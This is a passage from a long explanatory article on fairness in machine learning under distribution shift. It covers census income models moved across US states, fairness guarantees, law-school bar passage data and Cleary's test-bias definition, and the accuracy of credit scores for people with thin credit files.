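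They then moved the income cutoff and repeated a common experiment, correcting an income classifier until it satisfies demographic parity. A classifier satisfies demographic parity when it gives the positive prediction to the same share of each group. The corrections reduced accuracy much more with the cutoff near $25,000 than near $50,000. With one method, which imposes parity during training, the gap in false negative rates grew steadily as the cutoff rose. A researcher who used only the Adult dataset could conclude that parity requires little loss of accuracy, when the small loss came from the choice of cutoff.

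In 2021, Ding and colleagues published ACSIncome, a replacement for Adult based on the American Community Survey. About 3.5 million households receive this survey each year, and federal law requires them to answer. The 2018 file has 1,664,500 people and ten features, and each state and Puerto Rico has a separate file for every year from 2014 to 2018. Ding and colleagues kept Adult's $50,000 income threshold so that ACSIncome could be used in its place, but about 37% of people in the 2018 file earned more than that, compared with 24% in Adult. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) raises the threshold to $56,000 and holds out New England as the test region.

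With a larger and newer file, a classifier missed fewer high earners among both white and Black people, but the gap between the groups widened. In the rebuilt 1994 data, a classifier made of boosted decision trees missed 42.0% of white high earners and 53.5% of Black ones. In the 2018 data, a new classifier of the same type missed 33.5% and 48.3%, so the gap grew from 11.5 to 14.8 percentage points. Ding and colleagues attribute this to differences in base rates and to noise that more records can't remove.

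### Moving a model across a state line

Ding and colleagues trained a classifier on one state at a time and tested it in the other 49. Accuracy and the parity gap between white and Black people both varied substantially, and either could improve or get worse. Higher accuracy in a new state may only mean that incomes there are easier to predict. *Context matters for fairness* (Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi, 2022) tabulates 2019 data in which about 51% of people in Maryland and 28% in Arkansas earned more than $50,000. Labelling everyone a low earner would therefore be correct for about 72% of people in Arkansas and 49% in Maryland.

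A classifier corrected for fairness in one state, with a separate threshold for each race set to give parity there, could also lose that parity in another state. Even when the classifier was used in the state it was trained in, the same correction reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by close to 5% in others. Ding and colleagues also compared one national classifier with a separate classifier for each state, pooling the results over the whole country.

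| Correction | National: accuracy | National: parity gap | By state: accuracy | By state: parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| Transform the features before training | 78.7% | 16.6 | 79.4% | 14.0 |
| Separate thresholds by race | 79.2% | 0.3 | 80.2% | −0.6 |

The state classifiers did better even though each was trained on far fewer records. This suggests concept shift between states, since under pure covariate shift the best national model would also be the best for every state. But the evidence is indirect, because the boosted trees may have been too simple to fit the whole country well, and using a separate model for each state would help with that too.

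Changing the year made less difference than changing the state. A national classifier trained on 2014 data was slightly less accurate on 2018 data, and its parity gap stayed nearly constant. Both results also held after each of the three corrections that Ding and colleagues tried, including the one that imposes parity during training.

Ghodsi and colleagues looked at error rates instead of parity. They trained a linear model on each state's 2019 data and tested it everywhere else, then compared these models with a national model trained without the test state's data. The national model typically had smaller gaps in false negative and false positive rates, both between white and Black people and between white people and everyone else. Among the state models, California's did comparatively well for Black people. They suggest that it helped to have about 8,500 Black people in the training data,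 compared with 20 in Montana's.

So few records also make the test results noisy. If a third of those 20 Montanans were high earners, missing one more of them would raise the group's false negative rate by about 15 percentage points. A small gap between groups can also be misleading. Puerto Rico's model had similar false negative rates for all groups because it missed almost every non-white high earner and presumably most white ones.

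Reweighting the records and penalising dependence on race narrowed the gaps overall, but the corrected national model still had large gaps between white and Black people in Missouri, Montana, Indiana, Iowa, South Dakota and Arkansas. Ghodsi and colleagues propose predicting such failures from how closely a state's features resemble those of other states. The results in their summary give this little support. North Carolina's features are the most similar to other states' and Massachusetts's the least, with Idaho's in between, but the combined gap in the two error rates is 0.35 in North Carolina, 0.30 in Massachusetts and 0.17 in Idaho. Three states are too few to show whether the method works, but comparing features alone would miss any change in how those features relate to income.

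### Separating changed people from changed pay

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, a study better known by the name of its software, WhyShift, set out to measure that change. Their software splits a model's loss of accuracy into a part due to covariate shift and a part due to concept shift. The difficulty is that the two populations contain different people, so comparing their error rates directly mixes the two causes. The split therefore uses a shared population, in which a combination of features is common only if it is common in both places. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of features x in the training and target states, the shared frequency is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). The change in error then has three steps:

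1. Move from the training state's mix of people to the shared mix, keeping the training state's error rate for each kind of person. Any change is due to covariate shift.
2. Stay with the shared mix, but replace the training state's error rates with the target state's. Any change is due to concept shift.
3. Move from the shared mix to the target state's mix, keeping the target state's error rates. Any change is again due to covariate shift.

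Suppose graduates make up 20% of the training state, 80% of the target state and half of the shared mix. The model is wrong about 20% of graduates in the training state and 40% in the target state, and about 10% of other people in both. Its overall error is 12% in the training state. The error rises to 15% when the population changes to the shared mix, to 25% when the target state's error rates replace the training state's, and to 34% when the population changes to the target state's. By this count, concept shift accounts for 10 of the 22 extra percentage points and covariate shift for 12.

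The third step also includes some concept shift. If graduates' error rate had stayed at 20%, that step would have added 3 points instead of 9. The split can therefore understate the effect of a change in the relation between features and income. Calculating it also requires outcomes from the target state, so it can only be used to diagnose a failure that has already happened.

Liu and colleagues examined 86,000 model configurations on five tabular datasets and found that concept shift was the main problem in 80% of 169 pairs of training and target populations. They also found that accuracy on the training population was correlated with accuracy on the target population only when covariate shift dominated. Under strong concept shift, the model that is most accurate in its own state may not be the best one to use in another.

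Shifts between demographic groups within one dataset gave different results. Liu and colleagues trained models on the largest group in each of five standard datasets, including Adult and ACSIncome, and tested them on the smallest. They expressed the loss from exclusion as a ratio between each model's loss and that of the best model for the smallest group. They concluded that benchmarks of this kind mostly involve covariate shift. That is consistent with the small loss for women in Adult, and it is a reason not to assume that the loss would also be small for people working in another labour market.

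The evidence is mixed on which kind of shift affects income models used across state lines. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) uses a model trained on 103,021 people in New York and tested on 4,899 in South Dakota, two states between which Liu and colleagues had found both kinds. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) scored how much each variable shifts between two populations. Between states, race scored 0.26 and the income outcome only 0.0001. Between 2014 and 2018 within a state, the outcome scored 0.1 and every feature scored less than 0.01.

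The low score for income between states need not contradict the WhyShift result, because the score measures how much a variable changes between states, not how much error the change causes. The racial mix differs greatly between states, but race may add little to a prediction that already uses occupation and hours. A modest difference in what an occupation pays can change the correct answer for many people whose income is near the threshold.

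Researchers still treat the problem as open. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) uses the state data as a stress test because it is unclear in advance which model of the shift would fit. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) includes transfer between states among its tests of a newer type of model, which is pretrained on many tables before it is applied to census data. The output of a shift detector also needs interpretation. In *Explanation Shift* (2023), a detector compared later data with a California model from 2014 and rated Kansas in 2018 the most different state, with place of birth among the features responsible. Kansans and Californians were mostly born in different places, which may have little to do with their pay.

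### Guarantees for a population that will change

An agency that expects its population to change may want a guarantee that a fairness correction will still work afterward, but any such guarantee has to assume that something stays fixed.

In *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift*, Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022) assume that only the groups' shares of the population change, while the distribution of features and outcomes within each group stays the same. Users give their algorithm, Shifty, either the new shares or a range for each. Shifty trains a candidate model on one part of the data, then reweights the other part to match the new shares and checks the candidate on it.

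Suppose a candidate model may label at most 10% of Black low earners as high earners, and it does so for 14% of the men and 4% of the women. If men are 40% of Black low earners in the training data, the overall rate is 8%. If their share rises to 80%, the rate becomes 12% and the model exceeds the limit, although it labels each person as before. Shifty accounts for this shift in advance by giving each man a weight of 0.8/0.4 = 2 and each woman a weight of 0.2/0.6 = 1/3.

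It then adds a margin for sampling error and, if the user gave a range, uses the shares within it that give the worst result. If the result exceeds the limit, Shifty returns no model. This procedure guarantees that the chance of returning a model that breaks the rule in the new population is at most δ, which the user chooses, for example 0.05. The version that Giguere and colleagues tested uses Student's t-test, so the guarantee is approximate, particularly with few records.

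Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the Black and white people in Adult, with rules about race and a change in the share of women. Models from earlier methods sometimes broke the rules after the shift, and Shifty's did not. Given enough data, Shifty matched the accuracy of models without a guarantee and rarely failed to return a model. The researchers created the shift by resampling the same people, which ensured that their assumption held. A move to a state with different pay would violate it.

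*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, which Amir Asiaee and Kaveh Aryan published in February 2026, lets base rates change within groups while high earners and low earners keep the features they had, as in the degree example with a lower base rate. False negative and false positive rates that were equal across groups therefore remain equal. Parity doesn't carry over in the same way, because for a group with base rate b,

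share labelled high = b × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − b) × (false positive rate).

The degree rule from the first section labels 40% of people high earners in a population where 40% are high earners, and 22.5% in one where 10% are. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a classifier better than guessing can't satisfy parity both before and after base rates change, unless the changes in the two groups happen to offset each other. That exception may explain why Ding and colleagues saw a constant parity gap from 2014 to 2018. Similar increases in both groups' base rates would leave the gap nearly unchanged.

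The same equation can be solved for the base rate, which gives an estimate of a new base rate without new outcomes. If the false negative rate is 25%, the false positive rate is 16.7% and the rule now labels 22.5% of a group high earners, the base rate must be (0.225 − 0.167) / (0.75 − 0.167), or 10%. Asiaee and Aryan similarly estimate base rates from unlabelled data, then adjust the scores by Bayes' rule and choose a threshold for each group that restores parity.

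They tested the correction on Adult records resampled to have new base rates. With base rates of 20% and 25% in the two groups, it cut the parity gap from 14.9 points to 0.4 and lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 85.0%. With 15% and 40%, it cut the gap from 18.9 points to 1.3, but accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. Restoring parity lowers accuracy more when the groups' true base rates are further apart. It also conflicts with equal error rates. In artificial data, restoring parity raised the gap in error rates from about 3 points to 15. As with Shifty, the resampling guaranteed that the assumption held.

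Chen, Raab and colleagues limit how far each group's distribution may move and calculate the worst result within that limit. Under covariate shift, their bound on parity for two groups is

new parity gap ≤ old parity gap + Σ √(a(1 − a) × V),

with one term in the sum for each group. Here a is the share of the group that the model labels high earners, and V is the variance of the ratio between the new and old frequencies of the group's features. If graduates go from 40% to 50% of a group, the ratio is 1.25 for graduates and 0.83 for others, so V is about 0.042. With a = 0.4, the term is 10 percentage points. The degree rule would in fact label 10 points more of the group high earners, so the bound is exact for that group. But if the same thing happens in both groups, the bound allows the gap to grow by 20 points when it hasn't changed at all, because the calculation ignores the direction of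 each group's movement.

A second bound covers changes in base rates and multiplies each group's change by the difference between its true positive and false positive rates. Chen, Raab and colleagues checked it by training linear classifiers on a state's 2014 data and applying them to the same state's 2018 data, with a range of thresholds for women and men. The bound was larger than the actual increase in the parity gap, but of the same order of magnitude. When they moved models between states, the covariate-shift bound on parity was useful only for some thresholds. The real shifts fit either bound's assumption only approximately, so the results show that the bounds can be informative but don't guarantee that they will hold. Someone using the base-rate bound in 2014 would also have had to guess how much base rates would change by 2018.

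The audit in *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) lets people's features change but holds fixed each group's share and base rate, which Shifty and the 2026 correction allow to change. It measures the change by Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance that people's features would have to move to turn one population into the other. The audit finds the largest fairness gap in any population within a distance δ of the sample. With enough records, this gap is, with high probability, at least as large as the gap in the population the sample came from.

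A simplified version of the audit, in which nobody moves further than δ, certifies a parity gap of at most ε if

(share of people within δ of the model's decision boundary) / (smaller group's share) + current gap ≤ ε.

If 1% of people are that close to the boundary, the first term is about 3 points for a group that makes up 30% of the population and 20 points for one that makes up 5%. For Black people in Montana, who are 0.36% of the state's records, it exceeds 100 points, which is too large to certify anything. The simplified condition is stricter than the full audit, but Ehyaei and colleagues also conclude that certification is much harder when minorities are small.

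Ehyaei and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 people from each of eight datasets, including Adult and ACSIncome, and found that measured fairness was highly sensitive to who was in the sample, so sampling error alone can be a serious problem. On home-equity credit data, the audit's worst case was usually larger than the true gap, as it should be. That comparison used repeated samples from one dataset, so it tested protection against sampling error more than against a change of population.

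### When the group is missing altogether

No guarantee of this kind covers a group with no training records. Shifty's weight divides by the group's share of the training data, which is zero. With only a few records, the weight is defined but very large, so the margin for error widens and Shifty will probably return no model. Returning no model is inconvenient but safer than returning one with an unsupported guarantee.

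The Wasserstein audit could mislead an auditor more easily. It sets the distance between any man and any woman to infinity, so if the sample contains only men, so does every population within the permitted distance. A certificate of racial fairness could then be valid for men but not cover women.

Correcting for changed base rates requires the group's own error rates, and a training file without women can't provide women's rates. A file that contains only low-earning women can provide their false positive rate but not their false negative rate. Using men's rates for both would assume that the model has the same error rates for women, which is still in question.

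The bounds of Chen, Raab and colleagues have the same gap, since they compare a group's new features with its old ones. Once the women's features are available, an analyst can check parity without a bound by running the model and counting how many women it labels high earners. Finding out how many of those labels are wrong requires collecting the women's incomes. Records from elsewhere may help. For example, California's records on 8,500 Black workers could supplement Montana's 20, but only to the extent that schooling, occupation and hours predict pay similarly in both states, and 20 records are too few to check this.

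## Law school: predicting Black students' results from white students' records

Another standard dataset in fairness research is a set of law-school records from the 1990s, which can be used to test how well a model trained only on white students predicts Black students' results. Psychologists who studied admission tests asked a version of this question decades before machine learning researchers did. They found that models fitted to white students mostly predicted more success for Black students than those students went on to have.

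### The bar passage study

In the late 1980s, critics of affirmative action often claimed that most of the minority students it brought into law school flunked out or failed the bar exam, which law graduates must pass to practise. Nobody had national figures, so the Law School Admission Council (LSAC), the nonprofit behind the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), paid for a study of the class that started in autumn 1991. *LSAC National Longitudinal Bar Passage Study* (Wightman, 1998) reported the results.

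Of about 40,000 students in that class, 27,478 consented to the release of their records. By the end of the study 24,814 of them had graduated, and LSAC had bar results for 23,103. The records cover LSAT scores, college grades, law-school grades, race, sex and answers to a questionnaire about family background and goals. They follow each graduate until he or she passed the bar exam, or through five rounds of it. Fourteen states refused to supply results, so for 967 people the only evidence is a published list of those who passed. Wightman calculates that at most 64 of them could have failed an earlier attempt.

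| Group | Took the bar exam | Passed first time | Eventually passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19,285 | 91.9% | 96.7% |
| Black | 1,368 | 61.4% | 77.6% |
| Asian American | 961 | 80.7% | 91.9% |
| Hispanic | 520 | 74.8% | 89.0% |
| Mexican American | 398 | 75.9% | 88.4% |
| Puerto Rican | 128 | 69.5% | 79.7% |
| American Indian | 107 | 66.4% | 82.2% |
| All, including "other" | 23,086 | 88.6% | 94.8% |

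More than three quarters of the Black law graduates who took the bar exam eventually passed it, contrary to rumour. But the share who never passed was almost seven times as high among Black examinees as among white ones.

A model trained on these records predicts who passes the bar exam, not who gets into law school. Everyone in the study had already been admitted, so the records contain no rejected applicants. The machine learning literature blurs this distinction. Lahoti and colleagues, whose 2021 experiments also train on white students only, refer to "law school admission records" but correctly give the task as predicting bar passage. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) lists the dataset as law school admission.

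Some students also drop out of the data after admission. Black students were 6.8% of the participants but only 5.9% of those with bar results, mainly because more of them withdrew from law school. These shares imply that more than a quarter of the Black participants have no bar result, compared with about a sixth of all participants. A model of bar passage therefore describes people who got through law school, rather than everyone who started.

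Law schools had looked at more than test scores and grades, so the records include many minority students whom a numbers-only policy would have refused. Wightman, in the *New York University Law Review*, compared these students with the minority students whom such a policy would have accepted and found no significant differences in graduation or bar passage. Lenders can seldom make this comparison. Wightman's finding fits poorly with the 1998 figures, in which 95.9% of Black examinees with LSAT scores at or above the class average eventually passed, compared with 75.1% of those with lower scores. The two comparisons divide the students differently, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

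### Why one version has 28,000 records and another 1,823

Lahoti and colleagues used about 28,000 records in 2021. Wightman's closest count is the 27,478 students who consented, about 4,400 of whom have no bar result. Anyone who starts from the full list has to drop those students or label them. Labelling them all as failures would raise the failure rate from 5% to 20%, and a model trained on those labels would predict dropping out as much as failing the exam.

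La Cava and Moore (2020), in *Genetic programming approaches to learning fair classifiers*, list only 1,823 law-school records, with 17 features and bar passage as the outcome. They credit the data to ERIC, a US government library of education research, and cleaned them with code from GerryFair, an earlier project on fairness for combinations of groups. Their table also lists only 2,020 records for Adult, a small fraction of the original, so the small counts seem to come from the dataset versions or cleaning procedure they took from GerryFair, not from anything particular to the bar study. They don't explain either count.

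The difference matters most for the smallest groups. If the 1,823 records had the same make-up as Wightman's examinees, about 108 would belong to Black graduates, and about 24 of those graduates would never have passed the bar exam. La Cava and Moore put half of the records in the test set, which would contain about 12 of those 24. One more correct prediction would then change the share a model identifies by about 8 percentage points. Results from the two versions are hardly comparable, even when both papers call the data "law school".

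### A model that is 95% accurate and finds nobody who fails

A model that predicts that every graduate will eventually pass the bar exam would be correct for 94.8% of all examinees, 96.7% of white examinees and 77.6% of Black examinees, because its accuracy in each group equals the group's pass rate. It would identify none of the 1,200 people who never passed. A quarter of them are Black, though Black graduates are only 6% of examinees.

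A model with no useful features would make the same prediction whether it trained only on white students or only on Black students, because most students in both groups pass. Excluding Black students from its training data therefore causes no loss, and the gap of 19 percentage points between white and Black examinees does not result from training on white students.

A model can also be more useful without being more accurate. A law school that wants to offer extra teaching might use a second model, which predicts that 306 of the 1,368 Black graduates will never pass and is right about 153 of them. It misses another 153 who never pass and wrongly flags 153 who do, making 306 errors. The first model also makes 306 errors because it misses everyone who never passes. Both models are 77.6% accurate for Black graduates, but only the second could help the school decide whom to offer extra teaching.

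Because trivial predictions can be so accurate, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues measured performance by AUC, on which the first model would score only 0.5.

### What white graduates' records leave out

Wightman also fitted a model that helps to estimate what a white-only classifier would get wrong. It is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to get the log of the odds of an outcome, here passing on the first attempt:

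log-odds of passing = 0.22 + 0.08 × (LSAT score) + 1.53 × (law-school grades) − 0.27 for Black graduates.

LSAT scores ran from 10 to 48 at the time, and grades are measured in standard deviations from the average. The last term means that a Black graduate's odds of passing were about 0.76 times those of a white graduate with the same LSAT score and grades. Wightman's reported *p*-value implies a range of roughly 0.65 to 0.90 for that ratio. Letting the weights on LSAT scores and grades differ by race did not significantly improve the model, so the last term is probably most of what a model trained only on white graduates' records would miss.

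Black graduates had an average LSAT score of 29.4 and average grades of −1.05, after an adjustment for differences between schools. White graduates averaged 37.5 and 0.15. For a Black graduate with the Black averages, the published odds ratios give a 71% chance of passing first time without the last term and 65% with it. This six-point difference is concept shift. Most of the 30-point difference in first-time pass rates is associated with lower LSAT scores and law-school grades, which is covariate shift in this model.

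White graduates' records also cover the range of grades needed to predict Black graduates' results. Wightman's table of pass rates by grade implies that about 1,400 white examinees had grades around 1.5 standard deviations or more below average, more than the total number of Black examinees. A model trained on white graduates therefore has plenty of similar cases to learn from, unlike a model trained on men, whose training data has no examples of the category "wife".

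Excluding Black graduates from the training data would probably reduce accuracy for them only slightly. A rough calculation, not an experiment, can estimate the loss by fixing the LSAT score at the Black average, assuming that grades follow a bell curve and taking Wightman's weights as correct. With a threshold of 0.5, the white-only model would predict "pass" for about 7% of Black graduates for whom a model that included the last term would predict "fail". These are all close to 50–50 cases, so the two models' predictions would be correct almost equally often, and accuracy for Black graduates would fall by only about half a percentage point. That is close to the loss that Rolf and colleagues' formula implied for women in the census data.

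It applies only to people who have finished law school. An admissions office has applicants' LSAT scores and college grades but no law-school grades, so it needs to know whether the scores and college grades predict law-school performance equally well for Black and white students.

### Cleary's definition of a biased test

Educational psychologists have a standard way to check whether predictions are biased for a subgroup. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased for a subgroup if its predictions of the outcome it was designed for are consistently too high or too low for that subgroup. In practice, an analyst fits one line to everybody, or to the majority, and checks for such errors in the minority's predictions. Later researchers usually cite the version Cleary published as a journal article in 1968.

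Fit a line a + bX to group A, where X is the test score and Y the grade it should predict. The error for group B is then the average residual,

D = average over group B of [Y − (a + bX)].

If D is zero, the test is unbiased for group B in Cleary's sense. If D is negative, the line predicts higher grades than the group earns, which psychologists call overprediction. If D is positive, it underpredicts. A least-squares line always passes through the averages of the group it was fitted to, so the same quantity can be written as

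D = (average Y in B − average Y in A) − b × (average X in B − average X in A).

The first part is the actual difference in grades, and the second is the difference that the test scores lead one to expect.

For an invented example, let the line for white students be 1.0 + 0.05 × LSAT, and take three Black students.

| LSAT score | Predicted grade | Actual grade | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2.4 | 2.1 | −0.3 |
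| 32 | 2.6 | 2.7 | +0.1 |
| 36 | 2.8 | 2.4 | −0.4 |

The average residual is −0.2, so the line fitted to white students' records overpredicts the Black students' grades by an average of 0.2 points. The second formula gives the same result. If white students average 38 on the LSAT and 2.9 in grades, the Black students' grades are 0.5 points lower. Their LSAT scores are six points lower, which accounts for 0.3 of that difference and leaves 0.2. The line underpredicts for one of the three Black students, so D describes the group as a whole, not each student in it.

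A nonzero D is concept shift, in the sense used for the census data. A separate intercept for Black students would remove the average error, but the law restricts using race this way.

### The direction of the error

Early researchers worried that procedures suited to white students would predict grades that were too low for Black students. Temp (1971), in *Test Bias*, studied 13 integrated colleges with particular attention to this possibility. Cleary had earlier found no significant difference between the two groups' regression lines at two colleges in the eastern United States. At a third, in the southwest, the lines differed, but the predicted grades for Black students were too high.

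Predictions of law school performance err in the same direction. *Group differentiated prediction*, a study of Black and white students at 30 law schools, notes that researchers have often found overprediction for minority students when using an equation based on the majority. LSAC's *Analysis of Differential Prediction of Law School Performance by Race/Ethnicity* covers students who entered 148 law schools from 2011 to 2014. LSAT scores, college grades and the two combined all slightly overpredicted first-year grades, on average, for Black, Hispanic and Asian students. The error was smallest with the two combined. The correlations between predictors and first-year grades were very similar across groups, which suggests that the LSAT ranks students within each group about equally well.

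LSAC concludes that its results do not suggest unfair admission decisions. That is right as far as average underprediction is concerned, since applicants from these groups do not appear to lose places because the equation underpredicts their performance. But overprediction can do harm if the predictions are used for other purposes. A law school that used the same equation to decide who should get extra teaching would offer too little of it to Black students, because the equation overpredicts how well they will do.

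### Why the predictions run high

One explanation is purely statistical. Test scores contain random error, which flattens the fitted line. If only 80% of the variation in LSAT scores within a group reflects lasting differences between people, the observed slope is 80% of what a perfect measurement would give. In the example above, the true slope would be 0.0625 instead of 0.05. A real six-point difference between the groups would produce a grade difference of 0.375, but the flattened line predicts only 0.3. The remaining 0.075 appears as overprediction, even though students with equal true ability earn equal grades whatever their race. Unreliability would explain the entire 0.2 overprediction in the example only if the reliability were as low as 60%.

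Missing predictors can have the same effect. If study habits affect grades, and Black and white students with equal LSAT scores differ on average in the habits they learned in earlier schooling, a line based on LSAT scores alone will be wrong for one group. Mbekeani and Koretz, in *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools*, suggest that missing predictors may partly explain the prediction errors for undergraduates. Students of any race who come from certain high schools may do worse in college than their test scores predict, and researchers who ignore high schools will attribute the difference to race.

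At the 30 law schools, *Group differentiated prediction* found less overprediction where the equation was more accurate for white students, as one would expect if noisy or missing predictors were the cause. LSAC's finding that two predictors give less overprediction than one also fits that explanation. Neither result distinguishes noise in the LSAT from missing information, because a second predictor helps with both.

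However well it predicts grades, a predictor missing from an admissions equation can explain an average error for one group only if it differs between groups. *Measuring "Up"* (2024) found that, among 5,599 students at 14 law schools, those whose grades had risen during college earned higher first-year grades in law school. This growth hardly varied by race, so adding it to an admissions equation might improve accuracy for everyone but would probably do little to remove overprediction for Black students.

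*Group differentiated prediction* also shows that admission decisions can cause overprediction. Suppose a law school accepts white applicants with an LSAT score of 30 only if their essays and references are outstanding, but accepts Black applicants with the same score if theirs are good. If the qualities behind a strong essay also help in law school, the white students admitted with a score of 30 will do better than the score alone would suggest. A prediction line fitted to white students' records will then be too high for Black students at that score, even though two students with the same score and equally strong essays would earn the same grades. If the school had admitted applicants at random, this source of overprediction would not exist.

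One predictor missing for the bar exam is the region where people take it. Among people with equal LSAT scores and grades, the odds of passing on the first attempt were about twice as high in the Great Lakes states as in the Northeast, and about 0.55 times as high in the Far West as in the Northeast. About 37% of Asian American examinees took their first exam in the Far West, compared with 11% of white examinees. Adding race to Wightman's model improved its fit by 28.2 on a chi-square scale, but by only 16.7 once the model included region. Region therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of the difference between groups with equal grades.

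The remaining explanation is that something about law school itself holds Black students back. *A Forked River Runs Through Law School*, Clydesdale's article based on the same bar passage study, found that law schools widen the academic gaps between racial groups that exist at entry, and that preparation, effort, social class and type of law school do not fully explain the widening. Discouragement or unequal treatment could explain the remainder, but an unexplained remainder is not direct evidence of either. Noise in the entry measures could also make the initial gaps look smaller than they were.

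The mismatch hypothesis, a contested version of this explanation, is that affirmative action harms students by placing them among much better-prepared classmates. The raw pass rates give it no obvious support. Among Black graduates, 81% of those from the most selective group of law schools passed the bar on their first attempt, compared with 45% and 57% of those from the two groups with the lowest entry scores. But students at the selective schools also arrived with higher scores, so a fair test would have to compare similar students at different schools.

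Cleary's definition can't settle this, because it uses grades as the standard. If conditions at a law school lower Black students' grades, a test that correctly measures their ability will appear to overpredict. A perfectly accurate prediction might mean only that the test disadvantages them as much as the school does.

*Does the LSAT Mirror or Magnify* compared the LSAT scores of applicants to Boalt Hall, Berkeley's law school, who had equivalent grades from the same college, without using law-school grades. It found substantial gaps between racial groups and concluded that the LSAT systematically disadvantages minority applicants. However, the statistical artefact that produces overprediction could also contribute to these gaps. College grades measure preparation imperfectly, so if groups differ in average preparation, applicants with equal grades may differ too, and some gap in LSAT scores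 would appear even on a fair test. Matching on college major as well reduces this problem but is unlikely to remove it.

### Models that move from one university to another

Universities now use similar predictions to find students at risk of dropping out, and a university with too few records of its own may want to borrow another's model. Gardner, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models*, tested such borrowing at four universities with a combined enrollment of more than 200,000 students a year. The universities shared trained models but not student records. At each one, the researchers compared a locally trained model with models from the other universities, applied unchanged, and with ensembles of models from several universities.

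The borrowed models predicted dropout about as well as the local ones, and they were no less fair by the measures that Gardner and colleagues used. The ensembles brought no further benefit. More accurate models did not tend to be less fair. This result is more encouraging than the one for income models in different US states, where a separate model for each state was more accurate than a national one. But it does not show what happens when a whole race is missing from the training data, because a model borrowed from other universities could still learn from their Black students. Gardner and colleagues also found differences in performance for combinations of race and sex that did not show up when they examined race and sex separately.

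## Credit: scores are less accurate for people with short credit histories

Credit files vary far more in how much information they contain than law school applications, which all include an LSAT score and college grades. One applicant's credit file may cover fifteen accounts over twenty years, while another's covers a single card opened last spring. A model can therefore predict less accurately for a group whose files contain less information, even if it was trained on plenty of that group's records.

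### What a credit file holds

In the US, credit bureaus such as TransUnion compile files from lenders' reports and public records. A file lists a person's loans and cards, with balances, credit limits and late payments, as well as applications for credit, debts in collection and bankruptcies. It doesn't include income or spending. A credit score depends mainly on the number of accounts, the length of the history, past defaults, the share of available credit used, and the mix of account types. People have thin files, with few accounts or few years of history, if they are young, have rarely borrowed, or have borrowed from lenders that don't report to the main bureaus, such as some payday lenders.

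The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) estimated in 2015 that 11.0% of US adults had no credit file in December 2010. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) cut that figure almost in half.

| Share of US adults | 2010, as first published | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| File but no score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
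| Score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

The CFPB can't directly count people without files, so it subtracts the number of files from the number of adults in the census. The original data left out files that contained only deferred student loans, collections or closed accounts, so the CFPB counted their owners as having no file. The correction mostly moves these people from the first row to the second. The share of adults without a score falls only slightly, from 19.3% to 18.5%. By 2020 it was 12.5%, or about 32 million people.

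Kambara doesn't break the results down by race or income, though the CFPB plans to. The CFPB's earlier figures for different groups come from data with the same omissions, so they may need correcting too.

Among people with credit scores, *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* (2025) reports median scores of 768 for Asian, 743 for white, 671 for Hispanic and 604 for Black individuals. The gaps appear before age 30 and stay largely stable after that. A low score can still be accurate, so determining whether scores are less accurate for some groups requires data on who later defaulted.

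### Measuring the accuracy of a score

Blattner and Nelson (*How Costly is Noise?*, 2021) linked TransUnion files on 50 million people to property records and a marketing database. They studied people who applied for mortgages between 2009 and 2016. About 20 million of them got one and 27 million didn't. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses and combined all minorities into one group. Their low-income group was the quarter of applicants with the lowest estimated incomes. They tested VantageScore 3.0, a commercial credit score.

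People who were refused a mortgage can't default on it, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. This is a rough substitute. Among approved applicants, only 35% of those who fell behind on their mortgages also fell behind on one of these other debts, and only 42% of those who fell behind on another debt also fell behind on their mortgages.

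By this measure, the score's AUC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. The gap by income was larger, with an AUC of 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income ones.

These figures omit the people with the least information on file. Blattner and Nelson could observe a default only if the applicant had an open account, and 9% of refused applicants had none. A lower AUC can also occur without a noisier score, because people whose true risks are close together are harder to rank with any score. Blattner and Nelson use a simulation, described below, to try to separate the effect of noise in the score from the effect of similar true risks.

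### The model or the files

A score might be less accurate for minority applicants because the model learned mostly from other people, or because their files say less about them. In a revised draft from June 2021, Blattner and Nelson split the error in a person's predicted chance of default into four terms:

f(X) − θ = [f(X) − f_g(X)] + [f_g(X) − f_g(X̃)] + [f_g(X̃) − f̄_g(X̄)] + [f̄_g(X̄) − θ].

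Here θ is the person's true chance of default, f is one model for everybody, and f_g is a model fitted only to the person's group. X is today's credit file, X̃ is a fuller version of it, and X̄ is all the data that could help, which the model f̄_g uses. Suppose the shared model gives a woman a 12% chance of default and a model for her group gives 11%. The group model's prediction would be 8% with a longer file and 6% with bank records as well, and her true chance is 5%. The total error of 7 percentage points then consists of 1 point from the shared model (approximation error), 5 points from missing data (data error), of which 3 come from the short file and 2 from the missing bank records, and 1 point that no data would remove (irreducible error).

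Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants to measure the first term. The regression used 35 facts from each file, and the boosted trees used 219.

| AUC | Non-minority | Minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, shared | 0.835 | 0.786 | 0.049 |
| Boosted trees, shared | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| Boosted trees, one model per group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
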